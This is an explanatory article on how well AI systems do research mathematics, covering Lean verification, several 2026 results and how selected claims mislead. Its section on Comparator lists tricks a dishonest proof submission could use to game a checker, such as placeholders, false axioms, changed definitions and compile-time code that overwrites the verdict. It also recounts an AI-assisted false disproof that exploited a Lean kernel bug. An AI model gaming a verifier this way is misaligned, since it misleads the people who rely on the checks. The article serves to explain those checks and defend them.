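# How good AI systems are at research mathematics, and how selected results mislead

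## What research mathematics asks for, and what AI systems have done

Research mathematics is the search for results that nobody has yet established. Most of it ends in proofs, which are arguments that derive a statement step by step from accepted axioms. For decades, mathematicians used computers mainly to calculate and to check proofs that people had devised. Since 2025, AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on text to predict how it continues) have produced proofs of their own, and in the second half of 2026 some of those proofs answered questions that had been open for generations.

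The formula n² + n + 41 illustrates what conjectures and counterexamples are. It gives 41 for n = 0, 43 for n = 1 and 47 for n = 2. These values are prime, meaning that each is divisible only by 1 and itself, and the values stay prime up to n = 39. Someone who saw this pattern might conjecture that the formula gives a prime for every whole number n. A conjecture is a claim that its author believes but has not proved. This one is false, because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The case n = 40 is a counterexample, a single object that shows a general claim to be false, and anyone can check it with one multiplication.

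A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. If n = 41k, where k is any positive whole number, the formula becomes 41 × (41k² + k + 1), a product of two numbers larger than 1. So infinitely many values of n give a number that is not prime. No table can settle whether infinitely many values also give a prime, and nobody found an argument that settled it in the twentieth century. A precisely stated question with no known answer in the literature is an open problem. Resolving a conjecture means proving or disproving it. A proof that the formula infinitely often gives a number with at most two prime factors is a partial result, and leaves the question open.

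### Work other than solving problems

Somebody also had to write down the formula and decide that the question was worth asking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) divides research into a loop of six stages, and solving a posed problem is only the second. The first is discovery, in which someone notices a pattern and proposes a conjecture to explain it. The other four are verification, understanding why the proof works, communication, and application to other problems.

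Choosing definitions is also part of the work, and whole theories grow from these choices. For example, mathematicians choose to exclude 1 from the primes. If 1 counted as a prime, 6 would be 2 × 3 and also 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way would need an exception for factors of 1.

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, lists several goals of mathematics in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). They include solving problems, developing theories and techniques, training the next generation and making works of lasting beauty. Historically, these goals advanced together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which other people learned and textbooks later covered, so the number of solved problems was a tolerable measure of progress on the other goals. Tao worries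 that AI tools can raise that number without advancing the other goals, for instance by generating a correct proof that nobody understands.

There is less evidence on whether AI systems can find their own research questions than on whether they can answer them. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, applies the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI must generate a conjecture without human steering, and the conjecture must be one that people can state precisely and that is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. By that standard, no major conjecture had yet come from AI. The one that came closest, to which He contributed, was a pattern in data about elliptic curves that number theorists still study, but people had steered the search that found it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was more impressed by an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's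 model, which improved decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Axios' *AI is changing math*, Sutherland took this as a sign that AI could do interesting research and not merely solve the problems people give it. However, Anthropic's employees had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as the target.

### Models, agents, harnesses and Lean

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Developers train it largely on tasks whose results a program can check, and reward working that leads to correct results. The model uses much of its computing power while answering questions, as well as during training.

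By itself, a model only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, memory, a budget and repeated tries. If the model's output requests a literature search, for example, the harness runs the search and adds the findings to the text the model reads next. The model and harness together are called an agent. In one of Liu's comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 inside a harness called Rethlas gave a correct proof in 44 minutes. In Rethlas, a second agent checks each draft without seeing the reasoning behind it. The comparison shows that a harness can make the difference, but it doesn't show how often, because Liu works with the builders of Rethlas and selected the comparison.

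Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Writing a statement or a proof in such a language is formalisation. The failure of the prime formula at n = 40 takes one line:

`example : ¬ Nat.Prime (40^2 + 40 + 41) := by norm_num`

Everything before `:=` is the statement ("this number is not prime"), and everything after it is an instruction for Lean to do the arithmetic. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks the resulting proof. People still have to judge whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

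### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The entries below follow Liu's chronology except where they name another source or fall after 20 November.

- July 2025: An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think matched its gold-medal score.
- January 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, members of a catalogue of about 1,200 questions, of wildly uneven difficulty, that Paul Erdős posed or popularised.
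- May 2026: An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often a single distance can recur among points in a plane.
- July 2026: OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks more than fifty years old, which its model GPT-5.6 Sol had found, as Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reported.
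- July 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and above, found with Claude Fable 5.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down.
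- 6 October 2026: OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, a date that comes from Yang-Hui He.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, found with Claude.
- 23 November 2026: Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of calculation by addition and multiplication.
- 2 December 2026: Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

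The first entry differs in kind from the rest because olympiad problems have known solutions and a fixed syllabus, and contestants can train on a large archive of old ones. A research problem may have no solution within reach of existing methods, and one wrong lemma can waste all the work built on it. Progress after that first entry has been startlingly fast. As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* said that no single new result was a "world-beating breakthrough". Institutions have had trouble keeping up. In early December, the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, had not decided who should get the money, because its rules predate AI.

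### What three of the results say

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, with u the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any force from outside, they read:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f  and  ∇·u = 0

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, and the second is the condition that the parcel's volume stays constant. The open problem was whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, which is called blowup. The Clay Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official text contains four statements, and a proof of any one wins the prize. Statements A and B assert that smooth flows stay smooth, while C and D assert that they can break down.

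OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of C and D. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that for every positive viscosity, some flow driven by a smooth outside force starts from rest and reaches unbounded velocity in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded. Keeping the force smooth is the hard part, since an infinite force could trivially produce an infinite speed. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity all become huge, but they cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth.

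The approach drew on earlier work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built blowups by stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows on top of one another, although the combined force in their constructions was rough. Quanta Magazine reports that the AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem text, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

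Liu objects that OpenAI's theorem is "not the unforced Millennium Problem". That is true, but a blowup with a smooth force does answer the problem as posed, because the official text sets the force to zero in statements A and B and allows one in C and D. Whether blowup can occur without a force was a separate question, and many would call it the more natural one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof of blowup for that case too, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, though they had not released the numerical part when Liu wrote.

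Another dispute concerns the written version of OpenAI's proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the Lean code proves a weaker version of one lemma than the written proof states. If so, the written proof may have a gap there, but the Lean proof of the final theorem evidently uses only the weaker version. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described its prize process as "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

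VP ≠ VNP is about two formulas that look nearly the same. Given a square table of numbers, pick one number from each row without using a column twice, multiply your picks, and add up the products over every possible way of picking. If every product counts with a plus sign, the total is the permanent. If half of them count with a minus sign, according to a fixed rule, it is the determinant. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9:

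- determinant: 1·(45 − 48) − 2·(36 − 42) + 3·(32 − 35) = 0
- permanent: 1·(45 + 48) + 2·(36 + 42) + 3·(32 + 35) = 450

A table with ten rows allows 3,628,800 ways of picking. The determinant can be computed without going through them all, because the minus signs permit shortcuts, and the work grows only like a fixed power of the number of rows. Nobody had found such a shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none. Roughly, VP contains the formulas that can be computed with a modest number of additions and multiplications, and VNP contains those that, like the permanent, sum over all cases. The theorem is that the two classes differ, so no such shortcut for the permanent exists over the ordinary numbers.

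*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's proof followed about four hours later and shares some ideas with Anthropic's but differs at key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper.

The result does not settle the more famous P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. An ordinary computer can manipulate the individual bits of a number, which, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), leaves far more room for shortcuts than addition and multiplication do.

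The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, the infinite-dimensional counterparts of matrices. Every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvector, a vector that it only multiplies by a number, so it maps the line through that vector into itself. An operator in infinite dimensions may have no eigenvector but still map a smaller space into itself. For example, the operator that shifts an infinite sequence one place to the right and puts a zero in front has no eigenvector, but it maps the space of sequences that begin with zero into itself. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space (the standard infinite-dimensional setting, here complex and separable) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero space and the whole space. According to the solution that Anthropic posted on 2 December, some bounded operators have no such subspace.

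People have absorbed some of these proofs much more fully than others. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results of that week by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a blowup proof for fluids without viscosity, which has a readable paper. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof came second, with a clear strategy but a paper that still needed proper writing. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis came last, as it existed only as an enormous body of Lean code.

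### Tao's template for a capability claim

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao treats claims that AI systems are good at research mathematics as a template: some AI tools, at some cost and with some human supervision, can do some research tasks in some fields, at some success rate and some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and until all the blanks are filled, two people can argue about the claim while meaning different things by it. The following two examples, both from 2026, show different ways to fill them.

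| Blank | First Proof, second batch | The 90% claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | At least one of four systems, using models public by 28 May | AI, autumn 2026 |
| Cost | Tens to hundreds of dollars per problem | Not stated |
| Supervision | Controlled test conditions | None |
| Tasks | Ten research problems with solutions known to their contributors but never posted online | Any well-defined research problem |
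| Fields | A wide range | Every branch |
| Success rate | 7 of 10 | 90% |
| Quality | Expert referees asked for minor revisions at most | "Solved" |

The first filling accurately describes what happened in First Proof, a project in which working mathematicians contribute the problems and experts referee the answers. It is true partly because it is so narrow. If "at least one of four systems" were changed to "each system", the figure of seven would no longer follow.

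The second claim comes from Yang-Hui He, who writes that AI can solve the generic research problem 90% of the time, fully automatically. The figure is based on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark where each question has a single exact number as its answer, already known to the person who set it. The same lecture also gives a tally for 49 problems that were open when mathematicians submitted them. AI alone had solved five, or about 10%, and people working with AI had solved another five. Open problems are harder than most of what a mathematician works on in a typical week, and the tally will probably rise, but the 90% claim covered all well-defined research problems, including these.

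OpenAI produced its Navier–Stokes result with an unreleased model and about 10,000 agents running at once. Staff redirected the effort along the way, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing bill at several million dollars. The system's success rate is unknown. OpenAI had started agents on every open Millennium Prize Problem and some others, then moved them off the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked the most promising. Even a full list of what went unsolved would therefore not show how many of those problems the system could have solved with the same effort.

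## Whether the proof is correct and proves the problem that was posed

To calculate an AI system's success rate, someone first has to decide which problems it resolved. A problem is resolved only if the proof is correct and the statement it proves answers the question people were asking. Computers can now do nearly all the work of checking correctness, but someone who knows the problem still has to compare the statement with the question.

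### How referees read a prose proof

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary sentences mixed with formulas. A referee checks whether each claim follows from earlier ones or from a published theorem. The referee also has to fill in steps that authors left out because they considered them routine, and check that each cited theorem applies.

Even a short wrong proof can be hard to catch. Take the open question of whether n² + n + 41 is prime for infinitely many n, and suppose a model offers this argument:

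> For any finite list of primes, a positive share of whole numbers n give values that no prime on the list divides, and adding one more prime to the list never reduces that share to zero. So infinitely many values have no prime divisor smaller than themselves, and these values are prime.

Everything before "So" is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a value that isn't divisible by any prime on a fixed list can still be divisible by a larger prime. The list would have to grow with n, and the argument only covers a fixed list. In a long paper, the same gap could be in a lemma that looks routine, and the referee would have to check all the correct steps just as carefully to find it.

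A human author who is unsure of a step often hesitates there or explains more, so the referee knows where to look. AI-written proofs seem to contain fewer of these clues. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), the Fields Medalist Martin Hairer says that it takes a lot of effort to become convinced that an AI proof is right, and that AI "somehow doesn't write in an honest way".

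Checking proofs takes a lot of expert labour. In the second batch of First Proof, thirty expert referees handled 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). At two referees per paper, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would need 1,444 reports. Some of the proofs in those manuscripts turned out to need repair or withdrawal.

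Famous results get expert checking more easily, and few AI proofs will ever get as much as the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model produced in May. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the argument, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported. Nine mathematicians then wrote their own version of the proof, which Alon, Bloom and colleagues call "short, digested, human-verified" in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

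### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the question about the prime formula looks like this:

`theorem target : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ n > N, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by sorry`

The statement means "for every whole number N there is a larger n for which n² + n + 41 is prime". The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof, and to complete the theorem someone has to replace it with instructions that produce a proof term, a full record of the logical steps. The kernel then checks that record against fixed rules. The programs that help build the record can be large and contain many mistakes without doing much harm, because the kernel rejects a faulty record no matter which program produced it.

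Every proof rests on some axioms, and Lean has three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when mathematicians group objects into classes, related objects land in the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

In everyday use, a pair of blue ticks in the editor means that the kernel has accepted the theorem, but the ticks also appear when the theorem relies on a lemma whose own proof is still `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes this because it lists every axiom the theorem depends on, and `sorry` counts as one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, including all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Stricter checks are reasonable here because a system rewarded for passing a check can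 learn to pass it in ways its designers never intended.

The strictest check uses a program called Comparator. The person who wants the theorem writes a challenge file with the statement and `sorry` in place of a proof, and the submitter supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the program compiles both files in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports the results as data. It then compares the two statements and everything they depend on, checks the axioms, and rechecks the whole solution with the kernel. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling can run hidden code that could alter the challenge file.

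Adamczewski and Bloom, who use Comparator in a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, go through the ways in which a dishonest submission might try to pass. Applied to the prime formula, they look like this:

| Trick | Example | What blocks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder | Leave `sorry` in a lemma | `sorry` adds the axiom `sorryAx`, which is not one of the three permitted axioms |
| Assumed axiom | Declare the conjecture itself as an axiom | Comparator rejects any axiom outside the permitted three |
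| Changed definition | Redefine "prime" to mean "greater than 1" | Every definition behind the statement must match the trusted copy |
| Changed statement | Drop the condition n > N, so that n = 0 is enough | The statement must be identical to the one in the challenge file |
| Skipped kernel check | Turn off the kernel with a setting | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel from scratch |
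| Code that runs during compilation | Overwrite the verdict | Compilation happens inside the sandbox, and Comparator computes the verdict outside it |

Comparator still depends on the kernel being correct, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel had a bug. skybrian reproduces the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. Lean accepted the invalid disproof because the kernel was missing a check in how it handled a rare kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

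The bug could fool even Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A second kernel, nanoda, written independently by Chris Bailey in another programming language, did not have the bug. But Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda because it also exploited a different bug in that version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

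None of this gives much reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. To trigger the bug, a file had to pass an ill-formed definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such errors, and that is unlikely to happen by accident. Anyone can also rerun an older proof on the repaired kernel. But a second checker is well worth running on proofs from a source that might look for loopholes. The Lean Language Reference lists more kernel bugs in its notes on a later release, and some of them also affected Comparator when it ran without an external checker.

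### Two Erdős problems with a missing condition

A proof that the kernel accepts may still not answer the intended problem, a recurring point in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026). Two entries in the Erdős catalogue show how much one condition can matter.

Problem 124 is about sums of powers. Choose some bases, for example 3, 4 and 7, and list the powers of each:

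- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. For instance, 15 = 9 + 4 + 1 + 1, where the two 1s come from different lists. Every base d must be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) must add up to at least 1. Here the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* contains formal statements of two versions. In the easier one, the lists begin with 1, as above. In the harder one, each list begins with a higher power of its base, so the 1s are missing, and the bases must have no common factor. (If they were all even, for instance, only even sums would be possible.)

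The easier version has a very short proof. For any power x in the lists and any base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. The assumption about the fractions then implies that the smaller powers from all the bases add up to at least x − 1. So no power exceeds the sum of the smaller ones by more than 1. Every positive whole number is therefore a sum of entries, by a known result called Brown's criterion.

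If the lists for 3, 4 and 7 begin with 3, 4 and 7 instead, the same calculation guarantees only that the smaller powers add up to at least x − 4. That is not enough for Brown's criterion, so the short proof fails.

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, on the problem, and it proved the easier version. When Nguyễn (2025) reported this on the Lean community's forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew Erdős's problems should first confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, then confirmed this. Erdős had asked the easier question in two problem collections in 1997, so Aristotle had correctly proved something that Erdős asked. But the original 1996 paper, by Erdős and three co-authors, asked the harder question, and Bloom saw nothing in the new proof that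 was relevant to it.

Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the question in 1997, although it was odd that the 1996 paper didn't mention the easy argument. If that guess is right, the Lean statement matched the printed text but not the question Erdős meant to ask, and no proof checker can detect that kind of mistake.

In problem 728 the missing condition was an upper bound. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. Both a and b must exceed εn, where ε is a small fixed fraction. What matters is the excess, a + b − n:

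- On the website: the excess is greater than C log n.
- As intended: the excess lies between C log n and C′ log n.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* points out that the website's version is trivial. Setting a = b = n makes both products equal to n!·n!, so one divides the other, and the excess is n, which is greater than C log n for large n. The upper bound of C′ log n on the excess rules this out, because whenever a = n, the excess equals b, which must be larger than εn and therefore exceeds C′ log n for large n.

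For Erdős Problem #728, the AI systems proved the difficult version. Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle to produce a Lean proof that covers any pair of constants 0 < C₁ < C₂. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated the proof into ordinary mathematics and called #728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. A headline that an AI system solved an open Erdős problem would fit both #124 and #728, although the proof of #124 took only a paragraph and the version of #728 proved here had no such shortcut.

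An ambiguous word can do the same damage as a missing condition. Problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all numbers that belong to it. That share can keep rising and falling as one counts further, so mathematicians distinguish exact density, which requires the share to settle on a value, from upper and lower density, which don't. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the first part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the question for lower density stayed open. The catalogue's "solved" label on this problem therefore depends on which density is meant.

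Some formal statements leave part of the answer blank. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, in which the solver defines the answer. A solver could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and then prove in one line that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so a person or another program has to check how the solver filled the blank. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark avoids this problem by fixing each conjecture in advance and requiring a proof of it or its negation. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated into Lean, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warned that these translations might still contain errors and said that Epoch was looking for more expert reviewers.

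### The unit distance conjecture: 18 pages and 1.2 million lines

The unit distance conjecture is easy to state in Lean, but formalising its disproof took an enormous amount of work. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives almost 2n. Finer grids can give more. If the spacing is 1/5, a move of 5 steps along a row or column has length 1, and so does a move of 3 steps across and 4 steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting all directions, each point away from the edge has 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, each such point has 36 partners.

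Let ν(n) be the largest possible number of pairs. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better than these grids. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, gives the exact form:

ν(n) ≤ n^(1 + C/log log n), for some constant C and all sufficiently large n.

Under the conjecture, the exponent in the upper bound on ν(n) falls towards 1 as n grows. OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n with ν(n) ≥ n^(1 + δ). Computational Complexity notes that δ is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as n grows, so the result contradicts the conjecture.

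The construction starts from the reason fine grids work. In the complex plane, the move "3 across, 4 up" in a grid with spacing 1/5 is the number (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. It comes from splitting the prime 5 into two factors, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other. Each further prime that splits this way adds another two-way choice, which multiplies the number of possible moves. But each prime has only one pair of factors, so getting more moves requires larger and larger primes, which need a finer grid and many more points.

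OpenAI's model replaced the grid numbers with larger number systems, in which a single prime splits into many pairs of factors. In Morrison's outline, the same t primes give t·f pairs in a system of degree f (a measure of its size), so there are 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair. A counting argument shows that these choices yield at least e^(γf) numbers with absolute value 1, where γ is a positive constant. The number systems have many dimensions, but a suitable projection onto a plane keeps moves by these numbers at length 1.

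The result is a set of at most e^(Bf) points, for another constant B, with at least e^(γf/2)/2 pairs per point. Both bounds grow exponentially with f, so the number of pairs per point is at least a fixed power of the number of points, as the theorem requires.

The proof requires such number systems of ever higher degree, all of which split the same small primes. Their existence follows from theorems of the 1960s about towers of number systems. A prose proof can cite these theorems, but Lean's main library, Mathlib, did not contain all of them, so a complete formalisation had to derive the missing ones from more basic results. According to Epoch AI, the prose proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the library lacked one deep result.

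Other teams' versions are far shorter because they assume more or prove less. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes a version of 33,087 lines that the company's own AI system wrote. It assumes two textbook theorems from the 1960s, down from about 30 at the start. People had to check that the assumed theorems were stated correctly, which is some of the work Lean is meant to replace. A misstated theorem may be false, and anything can be proved in Lean from a false assumption. Buzzard found errors in how the first draft stated the assumed theorems, and the system corrected them in a second round.

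Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalises a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge. Several AI systems completed the formalisation in one working day in June 2026, with no extra axioms. The argument shows that for every constant C, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances. This is exactly the negation of what Erdős wrote in 1946, but it is weaker than OpenAI's theorem because it doesn't give a fixed gain δ in the exponent. All these versions support the sentence "Lean confirms that the unit distance conjecture is false", so a reader who compares their cost needs to know what each one proves and assumes.

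The conjecture is also easy to misstate in Lean. Morrison's notes specify ordinary straight-line distance because the most obvious way to write the plane, as pairs of real numbers, takes the distance between two points to be the larger of their horizontal and vertical separations. Under that definition, the conjecture is trivially false. If half of the n points lie on a vertical segment of length 1 and the other half on a copy of it one unit to the right, every point on the left is at distance 1 from every point on the right, which gives n²/4 pairs. Lean would rightly accept this proof, but it would have no bearing on Erdős's question.

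### Why a Lean requirement can understate ability

Suppose a benchmark had included the unit distance conjecture and accepted only Lean proofs. A model that found the 18-page argument would still have had to write most of those 1.2 million lines, or find an easier route, before its budget ran out. If it failed, it would have scored the same as a model that had made no progress. Adamczewski and Bloom allow $300 and 72 hours per problem, and they warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

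The extra difficulty also varies by field. Mathlib covers some areas of mathematics much better than others, and a benchmark in Lean can only include problems that can be stated with its definitions. When news about #124 broke in late 2025, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal, and Mathlib defined neither. A low score in Lean could therefore be due to gaps in the library as much as gaps in the model's mathematical ability, and a high score mostly reflects performance in fields with simple definitions, such as combinatorics and elementary number theory.

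A strict format also gives no credit for some achievements that mathematicians would value. If a model proved that an Erdős conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, many people would regard this as the most anyone could do on the Erdős conjecture for now, since nobody knows how to prove Collatz. The benchmark would count it as a failure. Human referees can give credit for such work and accept a proof that needs only minor repairs, but someone has to repeat the refereeing for every new system.

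### What each check allows a reader to say

- If a company posts a prose proof that no outsider has read, the reader can say that the company claims a proof.
- If independent experts have read the prose proof closely, the reader can say that they found no error. Experts can also judge whether the proof answers the question as people understood it, because they don't need to translate the question first.
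- If Comparator has accepted a Lean proof, the reader can say that the formal statement is proved. If the proof assumes other theorems, as Logical Intelligence's does, the statement is proved on condition that those theorems are true as written. The verdict doesn't extend to a prose version published alongside, which may contain gaps of its own, as in the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.
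- If a specialist has also compared the formal statement with its source, the reader can say that the problem is resolved in that source's wording. For #124, the accurate sentence is that Aristotle proved the version Erdős printed in 1997.

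## Whether the problem was open and the solution new

A proof can be correct and answer the intended question but add nothing new, because someone may already have published the answer. Lean can't detect this, so someone has to search the literature. Even a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the result is new, because the same idea may appear under another name or as a remark in a paper about something else.

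### What "open" means in a catalogue

Thomas Bloom began his catalogue of Erdős problems in 2023 for his own use, because he struggled to keep track of which ones people had solved. Erdős had scattered the problems over more than 1,000 papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). A problem labelled "open" in the catalogue is therefore one that Bloom and his readers don't know to be solved. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, say the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

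Some published solutions are hard to find. In 1947, decades before Erdős posed problem 707, Marshall Hall published an offhand example that settles it. The answer to problem 1089 is a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had answered Erdős. A search for Erdős's name would find neither paper. Both cases come from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 700 problems labelled "open".

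A problem can also stay open because hardly anyone has tried it. Problem 654 is whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia found a counterexample that fits in a paragraph. Half of the points are on the x-axis, at 2, −2, 4, −4, 8, −8 and so on, and the other half are on the y-axis, at 3, −3, 9, −9 and so on. (The published version starts with larger powers.) Any point on the y-axis is equally far from 8 and −8 on the x-axis, and likewise for each other pair, so the n/2 points on the x-axis give only n/4 distances. The other points on the y-axis add fewer than n/2, for a total of fewer than 3n/4. The same count works for points on the x-axis. A circle through four of the points would have to cross each axis twice, and by a school theorem about chords, a power of 2 would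 then have to equal a power of 3, which is impossible.

Erdős himself had called this conjecture "perhaps too optimistic". Elsewhere he posed a more careful version, in which no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia answered that one incorrectly. An "open since" date would have been accurate for the easy version too, but readers would have learned very little from it about how hard the problem was.

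### The ten "previously unsolved" problems of October 2025

In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote on X that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* compares the two posts. "Found solutions" could mean that GPT-5 had located existing solutions, but "previously unsolved" implies that there were none.

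Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems. *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math* (Ha, 2025) quotes him as saying that "open" on his site meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Weil deleted the post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder.

Some of the criticism then went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own". According to Bloom, the model had supplied references rather than claiming the answers as its own. Weil's post, not the model, presented them as discoveries.

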